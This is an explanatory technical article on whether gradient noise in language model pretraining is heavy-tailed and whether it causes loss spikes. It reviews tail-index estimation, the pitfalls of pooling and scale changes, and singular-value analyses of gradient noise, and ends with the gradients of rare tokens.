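# Heavy-tailed gradient noise and loss spikes in language model pretraining

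## What are gradient noise, heavy tails and loss spikes?

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in building a large language model. The model learns to predict each word in trillions of words of text from the words before it. An optimization algorithm improves the predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment relies on a gradient, the slope of the prediction error with respect to every weight. The algorithm estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the text, and the error in that estimate is the gradient noise.

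Over weeks of training, the prediction error falls, quickly at first and then slowly. Occasionally it jumps within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike, and it usually comes back down. A common explanation is that gradient noise in language models has "heavy tails", meaning that extreme values occur far more often than they would under a bell curve, and that these extreme values disrupt training.

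### The loss, the gradient and the update

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The next-token loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 13.8 for one in a million. The training loss is the average of these losses over many positions.

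*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is a technical report on six open language models. The largest has 375 billion weights and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so assigning every token equal probability would give a loss of about 12.4. Late in the first phase of the model's pretraining, its loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 41% for the right token.

Write θ for the weights and f(θ) for the loss over the whole data distribution. The exact gradient ∇f(θ) would require a pass over all the data for every single step. Instead the algorithm draws a mini-batch of B examples and averages their gradients. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then moves the weights a little way against that average, with a learning rate η that sets the step size:

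```
g_t     = (1/B) · (sum of the gradients of the B sampled examples)
θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · g_t
```

The estimate g is unbiased because every example has the same chance of selection. The expected value of one sampled gradient is therefore the average of all the examples' gradients, which is the full gradient ∇f(θ), and averaging B sampled gradients does not change that expected value. Gradient noise is the difference g − ∇f(θ). Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) used this definition when they argued in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that the noise is not Gaussian, and most of the later literature on heavy tails cites their paper.

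Gradient noise can be unbiased, meaning that the gradient is correct on average, even when most batches give a gradient with the wrong sign. For example, if the true slope for some weight is +1, nine batches in ten could give −1 and the tenth +19, which average to +1. In *Open Problem*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) use noise of this kind to show that an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient can move uphill on average. They present this as a warning about arbitrary noise, not as a description of real training.

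Developers of language models rarely use plain SGD. The standard choice has been Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight:

```
m_t     = β1 · m_(t−1) + (1 − β1) · g_t
v_t     = β2 · v_(t−1) + (1 − β2) · g_t²
m̂_t     = m_t / (1 − β1^t)
v̂_t     = v_t / (1 − β2^t)
θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η · m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)
```

Here m is an average of recent gradients, often called momentum, and v is an average of recent squared gradients, called the second-moment estimate. Both start at zero, and m̂ and v̂ correct for that, which matters only early in training. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. AdamW, the variant in common use, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). v averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β2) steps. The K2 models used β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95, so v averaged over about 20 steps. The original Adam paper's default β2 of 0.999 gives about 1,000.

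Adam responds to outliers differently from SGD because it divides by √v̂. If every gradient for a weight doubled, the numerator and denominator would both double and the step would stay the same. The step therefore depends on how the current gradient compares with recent ones. Under SGD, a gradient 100 times too large produces a step 100 times too large. Under Adam, the square of that gradient also enters v and continues to affect it for many steps.

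### How heavy is a heavy tail?

The tail of a distribution is its behaviour far from the centre. For many heavy-tailed variables the chance of an extreme value falls as a power of its size:

```
P(|X| > x) ≈ x^(−α)    for large x
```

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The moment of order r, which is the expected value of |X|^r, is finite only when r is less than α, because computing it involves integrating a function proportional to x^(r−1−α) over all large x. With α = 1.5, the mean exists but the variance, which is the moment of order 2, is infinite. If α is 1 or less, the mean does not exist either, so there is no expected gradient to estimate. The theory therefore concentrates on values of α between 1 and 2.

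The following comparison illustrates infinite variance by showing how often three kinds of variable far exceed their typical size. Typical size here means the median of |X|, because not all three have a standard deviation. The log-normal variable is e^(2Z) with a random sign, where Z is a standard Gaussian.

| Multiple of typical size | Gaussian | Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
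| 10 | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 68 | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | never in practice | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 94 |
| 1,000 | never in practice | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries. If its gradient noise were Gaussian, the noise would reach ten times its typical size in only about one entry across 3,900 such matrices. If the noise followed the Student-t distribution, this would happen in about 246,000 entries of every matrix.

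In the Student-t column, an event ten times further out is a hundred times rarer, which is what a tail index of 2 means. This is the border between finite and infinite variance, where the variance is infinite but the sum that defines it grows only logarithmically.

The log-normal produces more extreme values than the Student-t over the whole range of the table, yet all its moments are finite. Its standard deviation is about 55 times its typical size. The Student-t produces more extreme values only beyond about a million times the typical size, where no realistic sample has any data. Fitting a power law to the log-normal around 100 times its typical size would give a tail index α of about 1.3, which would wrongly imply that the variance is infinite. A measured α below 2 therefore does not by itself prove that a distribution has heavy tails in the strict sense.

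The strict sense, which requires infinite variance, also cannot apply to noise from sampling a fixed dataset. Such a dataset has finitely many examples, one of which has the largest gradient, so the noise has finite variance at any given θ. Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance*, therefore consider only training in which every example is new, and remark that it is rather unclear what heavy tails would mean otherwise. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, analyze the fixed-dataset case using a simple loss, log(1 + e^(xξ)), with data ξ from a Student-t distribution whose degrees of freedom lie between 1 and 2. The variance of the sampling noise is finite for any number of examples N but grows without limit as N grows, while moments of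 low enough order stay bounded. Large pretraining runs are fairly close to the case where every example is new. For example, four of the K2 models trained for 21.9 trillion tokens on a corpus of 22 trillion. "Infinite variance" is then best read as an idealization, meaning that the variance keeps rising without limit as more data are added.

Convergence theorems usually assume that the noise has a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, rather than a particular tail index. Several papers confusingly call p the tail index too. Noise with tail index α has a finite moment of every order p below α, but Gaussian noise also has these finite moments, so a theorem that makes this assumption allows for heavy tails but is not evidence of them.

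### What averaging does

The tail index matters in practice because it affects how much a larger batch reduces gradient noise. If the noise has finite variance, the error in the average of B independent samples shrinks as B^(−1/2), so quadrupling the batch halves the noise.

Averaging over a batch reduces noise less when the tail index α is between 1 and 2. The largest of B samples is roughly the value that each sample exceeds with probability 1/B, which under a power law is B^(1/α). When α is below 2, the other samples do little to cancel the largest, so the whole sum of the noise is about as large as that one sample. Dividing by B gives an average of size B^(−(1−1/α)).

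Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, state the corresponding bound. If the noise of one sample has a p-th moment of at most σ^p, the noise of the batch has a p-th moment of at most C·σ^p / B^(p−1), with a constant C between 1 and 2. Taking the p-th root gives the rate B^(−(1−1/p)), and p = 2 recovers the textbook variance σ²/B. Głowacki and colleagues obtain the same power of B from a different inequality. In numbers, leaving constants aside:

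| Tail index α | Noise reduction at B = 1,024 | Batch size for a 32-fold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 32-fold | 1,024 |
| 1.8 | 22-fold | about 2,400 |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | about 33,000 |
| 1.2 | 3-fold | about 1.1 billion |

At α = 1.5 a batch of 1,024 therefore cuts the noise about 10-fold where Gaussian noise would fall 32-fold.

When α is below 2, averaging also leaves the noise just as heavy-tailed, so a larger batch only makes it smaller. By the ordinary central limit theorem, averages of finite-variance samples become increasingly Gaussian as the number of samples grows. For α below 2, a generalized version applies, and the limit is an α-stable distribution with the same tail index as the individual samples. A log-normal variable has finite variance, so its averages do eventually become Gaussian, although a wide log-normal requires a very large batch.

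All of this assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a document produce related gradients. The largest K2 model used batches of 33.6 million tokens, made up of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. The right value of B in the formula is probably much closer to 4,096 than to 33.6 million.

### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Papers on language-model training apply the phrase to at least three different things. One is the distribution of the gradient noise, as above. Another is the spectrum of the data. When text is turned into vectors, it varies a great deal along a few directions and less and less along the rest. In many models the variance along the k-th direction falls as a power of k, and the rate of that fall is called the spectrum exponent. The exponent describes how variance is divided among directions. It does not imply outliers, because even exactly Gaussian data,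 which have a light tail in every direction, can have a power-law spectrum.

Word frequencies are also heavy-tailed. By Zipf's law, the r-th most common word in a language occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/r, so a few words make up much of any text and a very large number are rare. A rare token does give an unusual gradient when it appears, but the derivative of the next-token loss with respect to any output logit always lies between −1 and 1. Zipf's law alone therefore cannot give the noise at the logits infinite variance. Whether rare words lead to extreme gradients further inside the network is an empirical question.

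Researchers switch between these meanings rather freely. Yu and colleagues write that heavy-tailed noise arises naturally in language modeling, and cite a review of Zipf's law and papers on how unevenly tokens occur. They also cite direct evidence, and *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) provides some. It sampled the noise in pretraining runs of nanoGPT, a small open implementation, and reported heavy tails. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) tests an optimizer under heavy-tailed noise in a simplified stand-in for transformer training, where the input data is given heavy tails. This is a legitimate way to produce such noise, but it does not establish that real text produces it in the same way. *K2-Horizon* uses "heavy-tailed" to describe the heights of the loss spikes themselves.

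### Spikes and divergence

A loss spike is a sudden, temporary rise in training loss. To count spikes, the K2 team compares the loss at each step with the rolling median over the preceding 1% of the run. They measure the difference in units of the median absolute deviation from that rolling median, rescaled to equal the standard deviation if the fluctuations were Gaussian. A spike starts when the loss is more than 5 units above the median and ends once the loss has stayed less than 2 units above it for three consecutive steps.

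A gradient spike is a step at which the gradient, or one of its entries, is many times its recent typical size. Thresholds vary here too. *CAST* (2026), a paper on limiting extreme gradients, counts a spike at every step where the gradient norm (the gradient's overall length) exceeds twice the median of the preceding 100 steps. This threshold is low enough that a gradient spike can easily occur without any visible change in the loss. Gradient spikes and loss spikes need separate names because the causal question is whether one leads to the other.

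Divergence is a rise in loss from which the run does not recover. The same model can spike or diverge depending on its settings. In experiments with 1.3-billion-parameter models, *KiteNorm* (2026) reports a baseline that spiked at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 and diverged at 0.005. In large runs it is often impossible to tell a spike from divergence, because engineers step in before the outcome is known. One excursion in the largest K2 run was still above its normal level after more than 400 steps, when the record of that branch ends. The run had gone back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), so nobody knows whether that branch would have recovered.

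Such interventions are the main reason spikes waste compute. The K2 team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so even a restart from the latest one can discard more than 8 billion tokens of training. The deepest rollback of the largest model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. The Ling Team's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an Ant Group report on a model of similar size, puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at about 6.35 million yuan on high-end hardware. At that price the rollback would have cost about 0.9 million yuan, though the two models and clusters differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

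In the Ling team's experience, narrow spikes did little harm, while wide ones could hurt both the stability of the run and the finished model. The team skipped the affected update and retried the step later. If the spike came back, they lowered the learning rate for that step. Spikes probably also do indirect harm, because developers who fear them choose lower learning rates than they otherwise would.

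### The claim to be tested

Papers often state the full argument in a sentence or two. For example, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) begin *Can Entry-Wise Clipping Give Spectral Control of Stochastic Gradients?* by claiming that gradient noise is markedly heavy-tailed, that the depth and scale of language models amplify the tails, and that loss spikes result. They measure noise in a layer of GPT-2, an early language model, but their introduction relies on citations for the claims about depth, scale and spikes.

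Each of these claims could be true without the next. For the first, it matters whether the noise has a tail index below 2 or is merely far from Gaussian, because averaging fails as described above only when the index is below 2. Testing the claim about depth and scale requires measuring the same quantity in models of different sizes, at comparable batch sizes and stages of training.

The hardest step to establish is that extreme gradients cause loss spikes. Researchers would need to find an extreme gradient before a spike and show that removing only that gradient prevents the spike. In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026), two runs that differed only in their random starting weights spiked at different steps, although their ordinary fluctuations coincided. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batches that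 had set off spikes and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed later spikes. Neither result rules out gradient noise as a cause, because the noise depends on the current weights as well as on the batch. But both count against the simplest explanation, that an unlucky batch of text is enough to cause a spike.

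## Is gradient noise heavy-tailed when transformers are trained?

Theories of SGD have often treated gradient noise as Gaussian, based on the central limit theorem. Şimşekli and colleagues doubted that the noise has the finite variance this theorem requires. They wanted to explain why SGD tends to settle in wide valleys of the loss, rather than why loss spikes occur. Under Gaussian noise, the weights climb out of a valley gradually, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the height of the walls. Noise with infinite variance occasionally makes the weights jump over a wall at once, so the escape time depends mainly on the valley's width. They therefore proposed that every coordinate of the noise follows an α-stable distribution, with the same α for all weights, and set out to measure α.

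### Estimating the tail index

For a stable distribution, α is easy to estimate from how fast sums of independent draws grow, because the sum of K draws has the same distribution as one draw multiplied by K^(1/α). Sums grow as √K for Gaussian noise, which is the case α = 2, and in proportion to K when α = 1.

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the original paper, set out the procedure:

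1. Hold the weights fixed and divide the n training examples into separate mini-batches of b examples.
2. Compute the gradient on each mini-batch and subtract the gradient on the whole training set. Each mini-batch then gives a noise vector with one number for each of the d weights.
3. Join all the noise vectors end to end into one list of K = d·n/b numbers, called X below.
4. Cut the list into blocks of K₁ numbers, with K₁ close to √K, and add up each block to get the block sums Y.
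5. Compare the average logarithmic size of the block sums with that of the single numbers:

```
1/α̂ = ( mean of log|Y| − mean of log|X| ) / log K₁
```

For example, MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so batches of 100 give 600 noise vectors. If the network has a million weights, these vectors form a list of 600 million numbers, which the procedure cuts into 25,000 blocks of 24,000.

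They applied this to small image classifiers trained with plain SGD. In fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers, the estimated α was between 1.1 and 1.2. In AlexNet, a convolutional network, it was between 1.0 and 1.1 once the network was wide enough to perform well. Changing the batch size had little effect on the estimate, which stayed almost constant in 2-layer networks and varied within a narrow range in 4-layer networks.

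These values are surprisingly low. By the rule for averaging, a batch of 1,024 would reduce noise with α = 1.1 less than twofold, and would not reduce noise with α = 1 at all.

In *Why Are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2020) compared gradient noise in BERT, an early transformer that learns to fill in missing words, with gradient noise in a ResNet, a convolutional network for images. The noise was heavy-tailed in BERT and close to Gaussian in the ResNet. Many later papers cite this contrast as the reason language models need different optimizers from image models. However, Şimşekli and colleagues had earlier found very heavy tails in image networks, which is in tension with the ResNet result.

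### What pooling does to the estimate

The estimator is accurate for independent draws from one stable distribution, as Şimşekli and colleagues confirmed on artificial data over a wide range of α. Gradient noise violates these assumptions in at least two ways, and each can push the estimate of α well below 2 even if the noise of every weight is Gaussian.

The first is that different weights have noise of different sizes. In the example above, a block has 24,000 numbers and a noise vector has a million, so each block sum adds the noise of many different weights in one mini-batch, never repeated draws for the same weight. Suppose every weight has exactly Gaussian noise, but one weight in a hundred, scattered among the others, has noise 100 times larger. The noise from these weights dominates every block sum but barely affects the average logarithm of the single numbers, so the formula gives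 α̂ = 1.38.

Very small noise in some of the weights has the same effect. If half of the weights have noise 10,000 times smaller than the rest, the average logarithm of the individual values drops sharply, while the block sums hardly change. The formula then gives α̂ = 1.08, even though no weight's noise has outliers. This could happen in a network where many units respond to almost no images.

The second problem is that the gradients of different weights are not independent. The gradient of one example with respect to a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal from the layers above. If all the inputs are positive, as pixel brightnesses are, the entries in one row of the gradient all have the same sign, so neighbouring entries add up instead of cancelling. In the extreme case where all K₁ entries in a block are equal, their sum is K₁ times one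 entry and the formula gives α̂ = 1.

Şimşekli and colleagues tested whether the noise followed a stable distribution. They split the list of noise values into equal parts, added two or three parts term by term, and checked that the estimate of α stayed within about 0.05. The noise from whole networks always passed on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it narrowly failed for some networks, and in networks with 256 units per layer, the noise in some hidden layers was very far from stable.

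However, Gaussian noise with a different fixed scale for each weight can also pass this test. If the two parts are added weight by weight, the scale of every weight's noise grows by a factor of √2, which doesn't change α̂ because the estimator doesn't depend on overall scale. The small effect of batch size is ambiguous for the same reason. Averaging preserves the α of stable noise, but it also leaves α̂ unchanged for this Gaussian noise, because it shrinks every weight's noise by the same factor.

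In *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2023) used formal statistical tests to examine the two kinds of variation separately. They found that the values of one gradient across all its parameters usually followed a power law, but repeated draws of the gradient for the same parameter usually did not. One would expect this if the pooled estimates mainly reflected differences in gradient size between parameters.

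Those differences in gradient size across weights matter for optimization, since Adam's separate scaling of each weight's step is useful when the sizes vary by orders of magnitude. But they do not imply that any single weight occasionally receives an extreme gradient, and the argument about loss spikes depends on such gradients.

### Gaussian at larger batches

Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, tested the noise for normality instead of estimating α. For batches of 256 or more, a Gaussian described the noise best, at least early in training. If this is right, it rules out a stable law with α below 2 for the networks they examined, because an average of 256 stable draws is as heavy-tailed as one draw.

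It rules out only that much of the unevenness between single-example gradients survives averaging, so those gradients may still be very uneven. Normality tests are also limited in detecting departures in the far tail. A thousand draws will probably miss an event that occurs once in ten thousand batches, yet that event would occur about ten times in a training run of 100,000 steps. Results from image classifiers are also limited evidence about language models, where a batch contains many rare words and each document produces thousands of related predictions.

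For image networks, the part of the original claim that survives is weaker than infinite variance. The extended paper by Şimşekli and colleagues includes histograms of the length of the noise vector in AlexNet on CIFAR-10, taken at single steps. Each mini-batch contributes one length, so the histograms do not mix weights of different sizes. They resemble the histogram for Gaussian vectors at the first step but have a clear heavy tail by the last. This is plausibly because the network has by then learned most images and gets almost no gradient from them, while a few difficult images still give large gradients.

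No experiment can prove whether the variance of the gradient noise is infinite, because any finite sample has a finite variance. Researchers can only check whether the estimated variance stabilizes as they add samples. Zhang and colleagues found that it stabilized for the ResNet but not for BERT.

That is good evidence of a heavy tail in the loose sense, but it is weaker evidence of infinite variance than it seems. The log-normal variable from earlier, e^(2Z) with a random sign, has finite variance. The standard error of its estimated variance depends on its fourth moment, and it takes almost 9 million samples to bring that error down to the size of the variance itself and nearly 900 million to bring it down to 10% of the variance.

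### Noise that grows with the gradient

The 2026 measurements come from models that are still small but closer to those in use. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* reports experiments with a nanoGPT model with about 124 million parameters, trained on C4, a collection of web text. Each run took 10,000 steps with batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 2.6 billion tokens.

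The paper plotted histograms of the gradient noise across mini-batches for individual weights chosen at random. It compared each histogram with a Gaussian in a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the observed values and sets each against the value a Gaussian would have at the same rank. Gaussian noise gives a straight line, but the observed curves rose above it because the extreme values were larger than a Gaussian's.

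This evidence avoids the pooling problem because each histogram covers only one weight. All of it comes from the untrained network at the start of the run, so it cannot be an effect of the weights changing during training. However, the noise may be quite different in a trained network, and a quantile-quantile plot can show that noise is not Gaussian but not whether its variance is finite. The paper calculates numerical values of the index with the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues, which has the weaknesses described above.

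A more distinctive finding concerns the size of the noise. In place of the usual fixed bound on the p-th moment, the authors propose a looser condition for each weight i:

```
E|g_i − ∇_i f|^p  ≤  σ_0^p + σ_1^p · |∇_i f|^p
```

Here σ₀ is a noise level that is always present, and σ₁ sets how fast the noise grows with the true gradient. To test this, they saved checkpoints at fixed intervals and plotted the size of the noise against the size of the gradient. The noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient both at the start and after 4,000 steps, and they report the same trend in every layer. However, they estimated the noise by combining gradients from successive steps, and the weights change between steps, so the estimate may include some change in the true gradient.

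There is a simple reason to expect such growth. Take a regression with one weight, where each example has an input x and a target xθ*, and the loss is ½(xθ − xθ*)². The gradient of one example is x²(θ − θ*), and the full gradient is the mean of x² times (θ − θ*). Subtracting one from the other gives

```
noise = (x² − mean of x²) · (θ − θ*)
```

Both the gradient and the noise are proportional to the distance from the optimum, so no fixed bound on the noise can hold for all θ. As noted in the paper, the standard condition can therefore fail even in linear regression.

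### Can changing scale look like a heavy tail?

If the noise is larger at some steps than at others, a histogram that combines many steps will be heavy-tailed even when the noise at every step is Gaussian. For example, if the noise is ten times its usual size at one step in a hundred, a value more than ten times the typical size turns up about once in 200 draws, compared with once in 65 billion for a Gaussian of constant size.

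Gaussian noise whose scale changes from step to step can even reproduce an infinite-variance distribution exactly. If the inverse of its variance follows an exponential distribution across steps, the noise pooled over all steps follows the Student-t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A histogram of the pooled noise cannot distinguish this case from noise that follows that Student-t distribution at every step, however much data it contains.

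Şimşekli and colleagues made this mistake in their first paper. Their histogram of noise sizes in AlexNet was far from Gaussian, but in the extended version they report that it had combined noise from the whole of training. When they separated the steps, the noise at the first step looked Gaussian, although the heavy tail remained at the last step.

The two descriptions have different consequences for training. If only the scale changes from step to step, all the examples in a batch share the same scale, so averaging over the batch reduces the noise at the usual Gaussian rate. If a few examples within a batch have far larger gradients than the others, averaging works less well and one document can dominate a step. An optimizer can also adapt to a scale that drifts slowly, because recent gradients indicate what size to expect, but they don't help it anticipate an isolated outlier.

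Distinguishing non-Gaussian noise from noise whose scale changes requires freezing the weights, drawing many gradients, and dividing each weight's noise by its own typical size. The nanoGPT histograms from the start of training nearly meet these conditions, and they show non-Gaussian noise. Changes in scale therefore do not fully explain the non-Gaussian shape, but they could account for part of any tail index estimated from several stages of a run.

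### One large entry or a few large directions?

The gradient of a weight matrix is a matrix, and the noise in it can be extreme because a single entry is huge or because the entries form a pattern that strongly stretches vectors in one direction, even if no entry stands out. The singular value decomposition captures such patterns by writing any matrix as a sum of terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, where uₖ and vₖ are unit vectors and the singular values σₖ are ordered from largest to smallest.

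Song and colleagues examined the noise in a GPT-2-style model with 276 million parameters. They approximated the true gradient G by averaging over 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and defined the noise E as the gradient of one sequence minus G. Their main example is the attention value matrix in the eleventh of twelve transformer blocks, for which they drew 64 noise samples. The gradient of one sequence is noisier than the gradient the optimizer receives, because their training batches held 49,152 tokens, the equivalent of 12 sequences.

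To ask whether a few entries are responsible for large singular values, they first worked out how noise changes the top singular value of G. The top singular value is the maximum of uᵀGv over all vectors u and v of length one, reached at u₁ and v₁. Adding a small matrix E shifts the best u and v slightly, but near a maximum such a shift has only a second-order effect. To first order u₁ and v₁ can therefore stay fixed:

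```
σ₁(G + E) ≈ σ₁(G) + u₁ᵀ E v₁ = σ₁(G) + Σ_ij (u₁)_i (v₁)_j E_ij
```

Song and colleagues prove this with an explicit bound on the error. They place G and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks of a larger symmetric matrix, whose top eigenvalue equals σ₁(G). They then follow that eigenvalue as the noise grows from zero to E. The eigenvalue's initial slope is u₁ᵀEv₁, and its second derivative is at most 4‖E‖²/δ, where ‖E‖ is the top singular value of the noise and δ is the gap between the first and second singular values of G. The result holds when ‖E‖ is less than a quarter of the gap.

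The change in the top singular value is thus a weighted sum over all the entries of the noise. The localization ratio compares the largest single term with the whole sum:

```
R(E) = max_ij ( (u₁)_i E_ij (v₁)_j )²  /  ( Σ_ij (u₁)_i E_ij (v₁)_j )²

R̂(E) = R(E) / (median of R for Gaussian noise matrices)
```

R equals 1 if the noise has only one non-zero entry. For Gaussian noise in an m-by-n matrix, R is of order log(mn)/(mn). The normalized ratio R̂ is R divided by its median under Gaussian noise, so R̂ is about 1 for such noise. If the noise is aligned with u₁v₁ᵀ, the sum is large and every term is small, so R̂ falls far below 1.

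They compared the real noise with three artificial kinds. One consisted of 16 random directions of equal strength, one had independent Student-t entries with 2 degrees of freedom, and one was Gaussian with 5% of its entries replaced by Student-t values. The last column below gives approximate values from their plots.

| Noise | Rank correlation of largest entry with top singular value | Median R̂ | Top singular value ÷ largest entry |
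|---|---|---|---|
| Real, one value matrix | 0.79 | 8.62 | 10–20 |
| 16 random directions | −0.11 | 1.34 | about 35 |
| Student-t | 1.00 | 30.04 | about 1 |
| Gaussian with 5% Student-t | 1.00 | 10.50 | about 1 |

The real noise is closer to the heavy-tailed models than to the 16 random directions on the two measures emphasized by Song and colleagues. They conclude that a few large entries can dominate the singular values.

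The correlation of 0.79 is weaker evidence than it seems because it is computed across different sequences. If some sequences have larger gradients, both the largest entry and the top singular value will be large for those sequences, and the two will correlate even if the noise is Gaussian. The artificial low-rank noise could not show this effect because its strength was the same in every draw. Dividing both quantities by the overall size of each noise matrix would remove the problem.

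The median of 8.62 is more robust, since R̂ does not depend on overall size. A single Gaussian matrix would exceed 8.62 about 18% of the time, when the sum in the denominator happens to fall close to zero. But the median of 64 Gaussian draws would practically never exceed it, so the noise in this matrix is clearly not Gaussian.

In a 768 by 768 matrix, the usual size for a model of this width, noise with a single non-zero entry would give an R̂ in the tens of thousands. If u₁ and v₁ are spread evenly over their coordinates, an R̂ of 8.62 means that the largest term makes up only about 3% of the sum.

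The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Setting one entry of a matrix to zero changes its top singular value by at most the size of that entry. In the real noise, the largest entry is at most a tenth of the top singular value, so removing it would leave at least nine tenths of that value. In both artificial heavy-tailed models, the largest entry accounts for nearly all of the top singular value. Real noise has outlying entries, but its strongest direction must come from many entries together.

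The results varied across other layers and stages of training. After 1,000 steps, R̂ was far below 1 in nearly every layer, meaning the noise was aligned with the main direction of the gradient. R̂ later rose, generally above 1, most clearly for directions of G other than the first. The featured matrix seems to have one of the stronger correlations, since those plotted for all layers range from about 0 to 0.8.

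Song and colleagues also estimated the tail index α with the Hill estimator, an older method that uses only the largest values. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to a threshold and takes the reciprocal as the estimate. The tails became heavier as training went on, but the estimates are plotted on an axis that runs from 2 to 8, which suggests finite variance in most layers. The Hill estimator can be inaccurate on data from a stable distribution, which is why Şimşekli and colleagues avoided it, so values above 2 do not strictly exclude a stable law. Still, this measurement in a language model does not support the values near 1 found in image networks.

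Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, describe the noise as a few large singular directions. They too subtracted a large-batch gradient from the stochastic gradient, and found that a few singular values of the remainder were orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These "sparse spectral spikes" were also far larger than the signal and nearly orthogonal to its main directions. They take this as a sign that the spikes are pure noise. Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal.

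If the noise really is so much larger than the signal, the first-order formula behind the localization ratio does not apply, because the formula requires noise well below the gap between the signal's singular values. R̂ then still describes how the noise is arranged relative to u₁ and v₁, but it no longer predicts how much the top singular value will change.

The two accounts may be compatible on alignment, although they seem to conflict there too. Song and colleagues found the noise aligned with the signal at 1,000 steps, but they measured this relative to Gaussian noise, which puts less than two millionths of its squared size along any one direction u₁v₁ᵀ of a 768-by-768 matrix. Real noise could put a hundred times that share along one such direction and still lie almost entirely in others.

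Song and colleagues object that the low-rank model used by Jiang and colleagues has a bounded second moment and cannot produce the outlying entries seen in real gradients. This objection applies to random directions, whose strength is spread over all coordinates, but not to every low-rank matrix. In their discussion of limitations, Song and colleagues accept that uneven low-rank noise without a bounded second moment could also produce heavy tails.

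Such a mixture is likely because of how gradients are computed. Each token's contribution to the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of an input vector and an error vector, which has only one non-zero singular value. If both vectors have a few coordinates much larger than the others, this matrix also has a few very large entries. A single token with an unusually large input and error could therefore produce both the outlying entries and the dominant singular direction.

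## Where do the extreme gradients come from?

*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) lists several proposed origins of heavy tails in deep learning, two of which could plausibly apply to language models. The data may be unbalanced, so that a few tokens have far larger gradients than the rest. In that case, the heavy tails should appear even when the weights are frozen. Alternatively, the training process may turn ordinary noise into extreme fluctuations by multiplying it repeatedly, which takes many steps.

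Song and colleagues attribute heavy-tailed noise to rare expressions in the training text and to Zipf's law, but they do not test this explanation.

### The gradient of a badly predicted token

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector h, which encodes the preceding text, by an output matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. If wᵢ is the row for token i, its logit is zᵢ = wᵢ·h. When token c comes next, the loss is

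```
L = −log p_c = −z_c + log( Σ_j e^(z_j) )
```

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is the probability pᵢ, and the first term subtracts 1 when i is the correct token. Let y be the vector with a 1 at position c and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule,

```
∂L/∂z_i = p_i − y_i
∂L/∂w_i = (p_i − y_i) · h
```

A bad prediction produces a large gradient in a few rows. For example, if the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the correct one almost zero, the correct token's row receives a gradient of −h, the wrong token's row receives 0.9h, and all the other rows together share the remaining 0.1h. If the model instead gives the correct token a probability of 0.95, that token's row receives only −0.05h.

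However, the vector p − y is never longer than √2, so one position can contribute at most √2 times the length of h to the gradient, even though the loss at that position can be arbitrarily large.

A rare token can still produce a gradient that is extreme for its own row. Suppose a token appears once in every thousand batches of N positions, and the model has learned this frequency but cannot predict where the token will occur. The model then assigns it a probability of 1/(1000N) at every position. For simplicity, consider one weight in the token's row and let the matching coordinate of h always equal 1.

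| Batch | Share of batches | Gradient of the weight, times N |
|---|---|---|
| Token absent | 99.9% | +0.001 |
| Token present | 0.1% | −0.999 |

The average is exactly zero, so all of this is noise. Its standard deviation is 0.032, so the rare batch is about 32 standard deviations from the mean. A histogram of a few hundred batches would probably miss it. But the variance is finite, so averaging over more data reduces the noise at the usual rate. In batches a thousand times larger, the token would appear about once per batch, and its row would no longer have such outliers.

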